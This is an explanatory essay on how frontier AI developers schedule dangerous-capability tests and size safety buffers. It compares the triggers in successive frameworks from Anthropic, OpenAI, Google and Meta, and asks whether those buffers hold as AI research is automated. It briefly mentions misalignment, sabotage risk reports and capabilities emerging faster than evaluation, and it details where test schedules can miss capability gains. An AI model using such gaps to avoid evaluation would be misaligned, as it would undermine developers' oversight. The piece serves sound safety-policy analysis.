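# How often frontier AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities, and whether safety buffers hold when progress speeds up

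## Why the timing of safety tests matters

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do when it finds one. Anthropic (2023) put the first such framework into force in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies pledged to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise something similar.

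Most of these frameworks depend on tests, and a test helps only if its result arrives in time to act on it.

### From test to safeguard

Testing for dangerous capabilities starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to severe harm. METR found three to be the most common: a model helps someone build a biological weapon, helps someone carry out cyberattacks, or automates AI research and so speeds up AI development. For each path, the developer picks a capability threshold, the level of ability at which existing protections are no longer enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

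The developer then runs capability evaluations ("tests" for short) and compares the results with the threshold. Testers can't let a model help build a real weapon, so they use stand-ins such as expert-level questions, simulated computer networks to attack, and trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. If the results are well below the threshold, work continues. If they come near it, the developer adds safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Others restrict what users can get out of the model, for instance by detecting and blocking dangerous requests. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer is supposed to hold back the release or, in graver cases, halt training. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine contained conditions for halting deployment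 and eight contained conditions for halting development.

Stopping is the least reliable step in this process. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever its models outgrew its protections. In its 2026 policy, it no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would still strongly consider a pause in some circumstances. A developer therefore cannot respond in time without a timely test, but the test does not guarantee that it will.

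Safety tests completed before a model's release can still come too late, because developers usually deploy a new model internally first. Staff use it to write code or run experiments, and the company's other systems call on it automatically. METR points out that test results should inform internal deployment too, and that merely possessing a model with hazardous abilities is a risk if its weights are poorly protected. California's law also calls for developers to review their assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

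### Why a result goes out of date

Developers save versions of a large model, called checkpoints, during its long training, and each test result describes one checkpoint. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anyone relying only on the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated the newer one, which had the same model name.

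A model's abilities also keep growing after the main training run ends. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples or rewards it for good answers. Engineers then give it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and write scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, keep notes and call copies of itself. All this costs far less than the original run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the size of the improvements. A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times more training computation a model would need to reach the same score without it. In one case, a model learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, at about 0.1% of its original training cost. On tests of facts and mathematics, it then outscored a model trained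 with some twenty times the computation. In another, a model wrote a hundred answers to each maths problem and a specially trained copy picked the most promising, which gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a factor of five, and the extra training typically cost under 1% of the original run. The individual figures are imprecise, because the team ran no experiments and relied on papers by researchers who had an incentive to pick benchmarks that favored their own techniques. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Still, the general finding does not depend on any one figure. Someone with a small budget can make an existing model considerably better at a particular task after the developer has tested it.

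A model can also do better without being changed if it gets more computation when it is used. Current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they can solve more when allowed to work longer. McFadyen and colleagues gave a range of frontier models much larger than usual budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many fields. Scores on a software engineering benchmark and a medical one rose by only about 0.3 points each. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models they tested were still improving when the budget ran out at 50 million tokens.

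These averages call for caution because the FrontierMath sample held only twelve problems, gains differed a great deal between models, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any one of a model's many attempts was right. That rule is generous for mathematics but perhaps realistic for hacking, where an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in worked. The finding that matters more for test schedules is that newer models made better use of the large budgets. A test with a fixed, modest budget therefore understates models' capabilities by a margin that can grow from one generation to the next. A developer who repeats an unchanged test on each new model could believe that its models are approaching a threshold more slowly than they are.

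Testers try to correct for all this through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. They may train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, since a refusal hides whether the model could have helped, or train it on tasks like those in the test. METR warns that without such work, a test may seriously understate what a model can do. Even good elicitation is limited to the techniques known at the time. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what such models can do. Success at a dangerous task therefore shows that a model has the ability, while failure shows only that the testers did not bring it out on that occasion.

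Before the first frameworks existed, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that the risk of a model already in use can change as people find new ways to enhance it, and that developers should then repeat their assessments and update their safeguards.

### Measuring progress between tests

A developer can schedule the next test after a fixed time or after its models have improved by a certain amount. The second option requires a way to measure progress. Training computation alone is not enough, because methods also improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

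The usual answer is effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines in *The least understood driver of AI progress* as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 3 times the computation of the last one, using methods that are 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 9 (3 × 3), because with the old methods the developer would have needed 9 times the last model's computation to get a model this good. People often call the efficiency part "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI thinks much of it may come from better training data.

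The multiplication is only approximate because it assumes that a better method helps by the same factor in small and large training runs, which is sometimes untrue. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run about thirty times larger. Existing estimates of efficiency gains also don't fully capture post-training, where developers have lately concentrated much of their effort. And effective compute tracks general ability rather than specific capabilities, so a ninefold rise may bring a model much closer to one threshold and barely closer to another. Developers can therefore use a rise in effective compute to decide when to test a model, but not as a substitute for testing it.

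### The gap, the alarm and the next test

The gap is the distance between the newest model's ability and a capability threshold it has not yet reached. Within that gap, the developer sets an alert threshold, the test result at which it will raise the alarm. The safety buffer is the distance from the alert threshold to the capability threshold. The model's ability increases more or less continuously, but the developer tests it only now and then.

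The worrying case is a model that scores just below the alarm level. Under the rules, the developer continues development, and the model improves throughout the testing interval and while the next tests are being run. If the total improvement is smaller than the buffer, the next result triggers the alarm while the model is still below the threshold, and the developer has some time to put safeguards in place. If the improvement is larger than the buffer, the model passes both the alarm level and the threshold before the next results arrive, so the developer finds out only afterward.

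In its 2023 framework, Anthropic called this danger overshooting and gave practical reasons to expect it. Developers train models in a few distinct sizes, so ability can increase in jumps. Testing partway through training takes effort, and a half-trained model may lack abilities it would gain later. Serious tests are slow because testers will probably have to train the model further before they can judge it. Anthropic's remedy was to set the warning threshold slightly below the abilities that concerned it, test at regular intervals, and make the buffer larger than the interval between tests, so that training could safely continue during the tests.

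The same buffer also has to cover later enhancements to a model, which is why Davidson and colleagues recommended one. If safeguards are in place early enough, a model should stay below the dangerous level even after someone finds a better way to use it. But such an improvement uses up part of the buffer that the developer was also counting on to cover the wait for the next test, so a buffer that seems large enough for either purpose alone may be too small for both.

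### Why automated research threatens the schedule

Setting a testing interval means guessing, explicitly or not, how fast models will improve. Developers first made these guesses when people did nearly all AI research, and its speed depended on how many researchers they could hire and how much computation they could buy. Automating AI research makes its speed depend less on hiring. A developer can run many copies of a model at once and use any better methods or data they find to build a more capable successor, which can then do more of the research.

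How far this loop would run is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces fall on both sides of the level needed for the loop to sustain itself, and that a shortage of computation for large training runs could hold it back. But a testing schedule can fail long before that question is settled if progress is faster than the people who wrote the schedule assumed. The gap then closes sooner but the test dates stay the same, so a buffer that once covered the improvement between two tests no longer does. Measuring the interval in effective compute works better, because faster progress brings the next test forward. But the tests then come closer together on the calendar, and it still takes time to run each one and to build any safeguards that the results show are needed.

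Among the usual capability thresholds, the one for automated AI research also affects how soon models reach the others. Anthropic monitors it partly because automated AI research alone could speed up progress until the other threats on its list "develop very quickly". A developer that is late to notice a model crossing this threshold may also have misjudged how much time remains before models reach the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The crossing is easy to notice late because a model begins to speed up research as soon as the developer's own staff use it, which happens before any test that waits for a public release.

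## What triggers a new test in developers' frameworks

The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a numerical limit on how much a model could improve before the developer had to test it again. All three developers have since dropped those limits, Google by February 2025, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. In their newer rules, the main triggers for a new test are releases and staff judgments that a model has become significantly more capable or more dangerous.

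### Rises in effective compute

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI (2023) promised in its first framework that December to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including after any rise of more than twofold in effective compute or any major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute.

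Successive rises multiply, so a developer whose effective compute has grown 64-fold has gone through six twofold rises, three fourfold rises or only two sixfold ones. How long each rise takes depends on the growth rate. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses the example of a year in which effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a twofold rise takes a little under four months, a fourfold rise about seven and a half, and a sixfold rise nearly ten. Real progress is less even because much of it comes when a developer finishes a new training run.

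Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, shows how a developer could apply such a rule by splitting testing into two stages. Staff would first run automated tests in fields relevant to the capability thresholds, such as coding and science. They would then use the known relationship between computation and performance to estimate how much more training computation the earlier model would have needed to match the new model's scores. If the answer was four times or more, the new model went on to the second stage, comprehensive testing. If it was less, and the time limit had not run out, Anthropic required no further testing.

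So Anthropic used a test that took few resources to decide when to run the more demanding ones. Scores on this test reflect improvements in data and algorithms, so nobody has to estimate the efficiency gain separately. But Anthropic defined the measure for pretrained models, meaning models fresh from the main training run, so it left out whatever post-training added. Anthropic also described the concept as fairly new and said it might replace the measure.

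### Months of fine-tuning

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also limited the time between tests, to catch improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic's limit was three months in 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic changed it to six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because it had found that the shorter interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework called for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI had no comparable limit, although its preparedness team had to send the company's leadership and board a monthly report on risks.

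At the pace in Anthropic's example, ninefold a year, effective compute takes seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so a time limit of either three or six months would run out first. The compute trigger was in effect a safeguard against unusually fast progress. Under the six-month rule, it would come first only if effective compute grew fourfold in less than six months, a rate of more than sixteenfold a year.

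A phrase like "three months of fine-tuning progress" can mean either three calendar months or the amount of improvement that fine-tuning typically delivered in three months when the developer wrote the rule. While progress is steady, the test falls on the same day under both readings. If fine-tuning starts to improve models twice as fast, that amount of improvement arrives after six weeks. A developer that follows the calendar still waits three months, and by then the model has improved as much as it once would have in six months.

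The second reading is safer when progress speeds up, but it is harder to apply. It requires a reference period to set how much improvement counts as three months of progress. Without one, any three months would count, however much the model improved. It also requires a way to measure what fine-tuning adds. The compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated are one candidate, but they varied widely between techniques and tasks.

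Google DeepMind's wording could mean either an amount of progress or a period of time. Anthropic's sounded like an amount, because it referred to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods. But Anthropic added in version 2.2 of its framework that this was "measured in calendar time", because it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. It described a combined measure as an area of ongoing research.

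It was also unclear when the interval began and ended. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month interval, and acknowledged the ambiguity in its policy. Three days matter little, but whether a deadline applies to starting or finishing the tests can make a difference of weeks. In version 2.2 the six months ran until the start of comprehensive testing, which Anthropic hoped to finish within about a month, so two completed rounds could be about seven months apart.

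Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out its policy, could order comprehensive tests at any time. If a model scored just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. The officer could therefore, at their discretion, shorten the interval between tests as a model neared the threshold.

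### The move from numbers to judgement

In the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google wrote that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might represent an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. This version does not include the sixfold rise or the three months as triggers.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April of that year, has more detailed rules but still no numerical triggers. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, though it can make an exception for low-risk deployments, such as giving access to a few trusted testers. It requires another full assessment for a later version of the same model only if staff find "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and believe the change could materially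 undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. A much more capable version therefore does not require another full assessment if staff think the original safety argument still holds.

To make the first judgement, Google compares various checkpoints from after a post-training run with the last fully assessed version. Staff use general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and the kinds of data it handles, and they may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. This improves on the old triggers in one respect, because staff look directly at what post-training has done to the model. But a model can gain a specific dangerous skill while its general benchmark scores barely change. The lighter tests would help with that, but they are optional.

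Google says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. But it does not say how it would measure that rate or how much acceleration would call for a change. Without a date for the next full assessment, the people who set the alert thresholds have to guess how much improvement to allow for.

OpenAI similarly dropped the twofold trigger from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but did not mention the removal in its list of twelve key changes. The new version required tests for any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards did not address. OpenAI's examples included every frontier model it planned to release, any significant change in how people could use an existing model (such as letting customers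 fine-tune it), and AI agents that substantially advanced the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff used them. If OpenAI's forecasts suggested that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it would also test a checkpoint during development. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decided whether the rules applied.

The mention of internal agents is important for research automation, which starts with internal use. Google's one fixed trigger, the first external deployment, comes later. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it requires safeguards for high-risk internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. But it can apply that requirement in time only if someone has chosen to test the model before its first external deployment.

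One item on OpenAI's list is circular. OpenAI said it would test incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but someone has to discover the increase before the rule applies, and discovering such increases is a main purpose of the tests. Google's rule has the same problem, though less severely, because Google prescribes a routine check.

OpenAI did not explain why it had dropped the twofold trigger, but a change in the technology may be part of the reason. It said that models that reason at length before answering had allowed it to add new capabilities with less training, and therefore to release better models more often. A trigger based on the main training run would miss much of that improvement. OpenAI responded with automated tests that were practical to run on every model the rules covered, and occasional "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated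 results could be trusted.

One advantage of release-based rules over a fixed interval is that testing becomes more frequent when releases do. A developer that releases a new frontier model every two months, and tests each one, will test more often than the old six-month limit required. But a developer's most capable models may be ones it doesn't release. A release trigger never applies to a model the developer keeps for its own research, however quickly that model improves.

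Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, combines a release rule with a looser process during development. Before and during training, Meta compares a new model with a group of similar existing models and treats unexpected performance or early signs of a relevant skill as reasons to test further. For example, once a model reaches a certain level of coding ability, Meta would typically test whether it could help with cyberattacks. Similarly, under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was to begin testing for full automation of AI research once a model could handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

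Meta requires a new preparedness report, its public account of a model's tests and safeguards, when it releases a newly trained frontier model or significantly updates an old one. An update is significant if Meta has used substantially more computation than the total used for the last version with a published report, or if the model has crossed a risk threshold. New tools or scaffolding also count if they materially increase dangerous capabilities. Comparing each update with the last reported version is sensible because it prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by spreading a large increase over several small releases. However, Meta doesn't say how much more computation is substantial, and the computation test ignores gains from more efficient methods.

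When Meta considers a modification non-material, the modified model keeps the original model's risk rating, even if the modification increases a dangerous capability. Several such modifications could add up to a material change without triggering a new report, unless staff compare the result with the original model, not just the previous version. Meta is unusually direct about the risk that testing falls behind development. Its list of scenarios that could lead to a loss of control over AI includes development accelerating until new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them.

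### A duty to test and a duty to publish

Anthropic has taken a different approach from Google and OpenAI. It has dropped the fourfold rise and the six months of fine-tuning as triggers for a new test, and its schedule now applies to publication. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the dangers of its models, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

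Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It must include every publicly deployed model. It must also include internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by automating research or through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. This last condition is useful because it depends on how staff use the model, which Anthropic can observe without running a test.

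Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that staff could write a thorough report without having to include last-minute changes, but this causes some delay. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, publishes that report 30 days later and then takes the full six months to publish the next one, the model first appears in a Risk Report about seven months after its release. Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety, when it releases a new model, so the public has some information in the meantime.

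Separate rules apply to larger jumps in capability. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. There is no deadline for making that determination. If staff used a model for two months before Anthropic made it, Anthropic could publish the analysis three months after they began and still comply. The internal rule also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, so a large increase in a model's ability to help develop them would not by itself start the 30 days.

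A duty to publish test results does not always require new tests. Anthropic must include capability test results for each model in a Risk Report, so it cannot avoid testing altogether, but its policy sets no limit on how old those results can be. A developer could meet the publication deadline with tests from the model's release, even if its engineers had since found better ways to use the model. A developer can also test every week without publishing anything, and then outsiders cannot know whether it kept to its schedule or what it found.

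Publication creates pressure that an internal testing rule lacks. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to review the decisions it has made since the last report to deploy such models internally, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given new information. A serious misjudgement would therefore become public, though possibly months late. Meta's arrangement for internal models is less open. Meta says it will regularly assess the risks of using them and give authorities a summary "as appropriate", with faster updates if it sees an unprecedentedly rapid increase in relevant capabilities.

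Anthropic's difficulties with testing may partly explain its emphasis on reports. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. But it said ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded its previous model, Opus 4.5. When tests no longer give a clear answer, publishing the reasoning at least lets others challenge it.

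The table lists the main rules in order of date. The last two rows include duties to publish as well as triggers for tests.

| Developer and date | Improvement in the model | Time limit | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 3 months | None |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold rise in effective compute | None; tests "continually" | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
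| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold rise in effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | 6 months of fine-tuning, by the calendar | Decision of the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google, February 2025 | Possible "exceptional" increase | None; tests "regularly" | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Unexpectedly significant increase from an update | None | Release of a frontier model; major internal agent; new conditions of use |
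| Google, April 2026 | "Material" increase that could undermine the safety argument | None | First external deployment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly greater capability (public models) or risk (internal models): separate analysis | Risk Report every 3–6 months | None |
| Meta, version 2 | Substantially more computation, or material rise in dangerous capability: new report | None | Release of a newly trained frontier model |

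### The dispute over flexibility

Developers have practical reasons for preferring judgement to fixed numbers. Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 technically broke its policy, but Anthropic said the extra time had let its staff bring out more of the model's ability and so produce better tests. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. It had also found that specific testing methods could become outdated as research advanced. OpenAI wanted methods that could keep up with more frequent releases, and Google describes its framework as early work that it expects to change substantially.

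The compute thresholds were always rough. Nobody had shown that danger rises noticeably after a fourfold increase in effective compute rather than a threefold or fivefold one, and effective compute was itself an experimental measure. A developer that followed such a rule strictly could rush to test a harmless update and overlook a new tool that made an old model dangerous.

The case against flexibility is that outsiders cannot check it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria they had drawn up, giving less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments.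 Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies partly on how often they commit to testing. Anthropic scored 100% on this criterion because it was the only company to specify both a fixed time and a rise in compute as triggers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues also found that Google used more discretionary wording than Meta, which helps explain why Google scored slightly lower overall, 20% against Meta's 21%, although other ratings put Google well ahead.

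These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues did not examine how often the companies actually test, and a developer with a vague policy may test constantly. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good enough, so a high score for frequency does not show that an interval of three or six months is short enough. Their judgement was partly subjective, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. But the basic finding about test frequency is easy to confirm by reading the documents. The best score is already out of date because it was for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

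Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can be reasonable while the field is still learning, but they object that a framework that leaves much to the company's discretion works as an internal guide while giving regulators and the public little to hold the company to. This matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Proving that a company missed a six-month deadline is much easier than proving that it failed to notice a "material" improvement, so the law may also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

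Triggers that depend on judgement have a more basic problem. A developer that retests a model only after noticing that it has improved will not test the improvements it misses, which are the ones that most need testing. It is most likely to miss them when it is busy and each new version seems only a little better than the last. A fixed interval makes the developer test even when nobody suspects an improvement, but it allows too much to change between tests when progress speeds up.

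A developer can use both a fixed rule and its own judgment to decide when to test. Most arguments for flexibility are reasons to test earlier, or with better methods, than a fixed rule would require. Anthropic's complaint about rushed work is an exception, but it supports a longer interval between tests rather than no set interval. Stelling and colleagues note that Microsoft commits to retesting its models at least every six months to see what post-training has added. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework went further by requiring comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months, whichever came first. The Responsible Scaling Officer could add a test to that schedule but could not skip one.

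## How a safety buffer is built, and how well it can be measured

A trigger limits how much a model can improve between tests, and a safety buffer has to be larger than that limit. The clearest example is Anthropic's first policy, which called for testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. About a year later, Anthropic dropped the sixfold target because it had found that it could not confidently predict a gap that large.

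### Setting the alarm

The developer first chooses a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. To get a warning before a model reaches that threshold, the developer looks for an easier task that models should master earlier. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests using simplified versions of the dangerous task or separate steps of it. For example, one step in breaking into a company's servers is spotting weaknesses in its login system, and testers can make this easier by giving the model the relevant information in advance. The developer then sets the alert threshold at a certain score on the easier task.

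Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 100 units. A model at 99 units passes the test, and under the fourfold rule the developer can train it to 396 units before testing again. That test raises the alarm, but effective compute must still rise about 1.5-fold (6 ÷ 4) before the model becomes dangerous. This margin allowed Anthropic to plan on training safely while testers worked.

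The drawback of a large buffer is that the alarm will sometimes go off when the model is still far from the threshold. If the next set of safeguards was not ready by then, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, staff would write a new one and revise the policy before training resumed. If the model had already passed the threshold, they would lock down its weights immediately, and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also expected that more dangerous thresholds might require a test at every twofold rise, or a larger buffer.

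Google gives no number for its buffer. It designs its alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment, and it can base them on test results, expert judgement and other information. If progress is too fast for the buffer, Google may test more often or move the threshold. Testing more often takes more staff time. Lowering the threshold takes no extra tests, but the newest model may already be above the new threshold, which would trigger the alert immediately.

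Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If staff conclude that the model is still far away and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold instead, because a threshold that has already been reached can't give warning about the next model. But raising the threshold shrinks the buffer, which is safe only if staff have judged the remaining distance correctly. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar correction but, unlike Google's framework, required training to stay paused until the correction was complete.

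### What the buffer has to absorb

A developer can plan for growth before the next test, but the rest of the buffer has to cover mistakes and surprises, including weak elicitation. If a determined user can get more out of a model than the testers did, the model was closer to the threshold than its score suggested. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But picking the best of many answers was worth a factor of more than 26 in Davidson and colleagues' maths example, so the gain from a single missing technique can exceed a sixfold buffer on the tasks it suits.

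The size of this problem depends on the threshold. For weapons and cyberattacks, outsiders may try much harder than the testers. For AI research, Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into using its models than it does itself, so it can also judge the models' ability from its own progress.

The buffer also has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model already included any capability a user could add with known methods for less than 1% of the training cost, so those methods should not have used up any of the buffer. New methods would use it up, and most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey each produced a gain large enough to use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated informally that post-training improvements had been equivalent to roughly tripling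 effective compute each year since 2018. At that rate, they would use up a remaining 1.5-fold buffer in about four and a half months.

Anthropic combined this figure with estimates for growth in computation (4.2 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times) to get total growth of about 35 times a year. At that rate, a model improves by a factor of 2.4 in three months and 5.9 in six. The same revision lengthened Anthropic's time limit from three months to six and removed the sixfold buffer. If Anthropic had kept the buffer, ordinary progress between two tests could have left almost no room in it for errors.

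More recent evidence suggests that gains after training depend heavily on the task. In McFadyen and colleagues' 2026 tests, larger token budgets helped with hacking but barely with software engineering. METR found something similar for software in late 2025 when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt. The benefit was modest beyond 5 million. OpenAI's scaffolding, the Codex tool, seemed to do worse than METR's. A buffer for cyberattacks therefore probably needs to allow more for later improvements than one based on ordinary programming. It is hard to say how much more, because the results are test scores and task lengths, which can't simply be subtracted from a buffer measured in effective compute.

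Measurements of a model's ability also have wide margins of error. METR summarizes ability as a time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long human experts take) at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR has found that time horizons double every seven months over the long run, and every four months more recently. Going from the bottom of the interval to the top would take about 16 months at the slower rate and about 9 months at the faster one.

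Comparisons between models are more reliable than this suggests, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models alike. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and the estimate for the earlier GPT-5 rose by the same proportion. Testers can therefore be fairly sure that one model is better than another but very unsure how far either is from a fixed threshold, which is the distance a buffer depends on.

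When a developer measures a buffer as a multiple of effective compute, these losses multiply. If a test understates a model's capabilities by a factor of 1.3 and new tools later add another factor of 1.3, the combined loss is a factor of about 1.7, which is more than the 1.5 that Anthropic's design left over.

### Predicting where the danger begins

In the example above, the dangerous ability appeared at 600 units. A real developer doesn't know that number, because the first dangerous model doesn't exist yet. To place an alarm sixfold below the threshold, the developer has to work out what a model with one-sixth of that first dangerous model's effective compute would score.

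Setting a safety buffer in terms of effective compute requires a reliable curve relating effective compute to dangerous ability. Testers can give the same test to a series of models, plot their scores against effective compute and extend the line. They also need to know which score corresponds to real danger, which the plot doesn't show. A model that answers most questions about bioweapons correctly may still be little help to someone in a laboratory, or it may have become useful well before it reached that score. The curve can also bend when a task has many steps and the model must get all of them right, because steady improvement on each step can produce a sudden rise in success on the whole task.

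Anthropic was far from having such a curve after its first year under the policy. In its October 2024 review of that year, it admitted that its tests in one domain, which it did not name, had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques were not "capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

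Anthropic had therefore not shown that it was meeting its target of a sixfold buffer in that domain. The admission also casts doubt on the buffers in the other domains, because even a test designed for the purpose would have needed a prediction that the available techniques could not provide.

In the new policy, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts. Staff would estimate how much elicitation might improve and how well the model would do on the same tasks by the next round of testing. They also had to leave headroom in case someone improved a model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or stole it and improved it elsewhere. Anthropic said estimating these effects was very difficult. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

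This rule is safer than a fixed buffer in one way, because a developer that is uncertain should strengthen its safeguards. Under a fixed buffer, a developer that measures badly may continue in false confidence. But the company decides whether its own argument is good enough, and without a number, outsiders can't easily tell if the required distance has shrunk. By July 2026 Anthropic still had no numerical buffer, and it wrote that it could not specify in much detail ahead of time which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold.

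Forecasts of general ability have done somewhat better. METR projected two trends, one with the time horizon doubling every seven months and one with it doubling every four, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between them, within the margin of error of both. But the trends soon diverge. After a year, the time horizon is about 3.3 times as long on the slower trend and 8 times as long on the faster one. METR had also been making forward projections for only about eight months. And because its trend tracks software ability over calendar time, even a perfect forecast could not be used to work out how much effective compute separates a model from the ability to help build a weapon.

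### The Mythos Preview jump

In 2024, Anthropic accepted rough buffers on the grounds that progress was fairly smooth. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the existing trend, and did not make it generally available.

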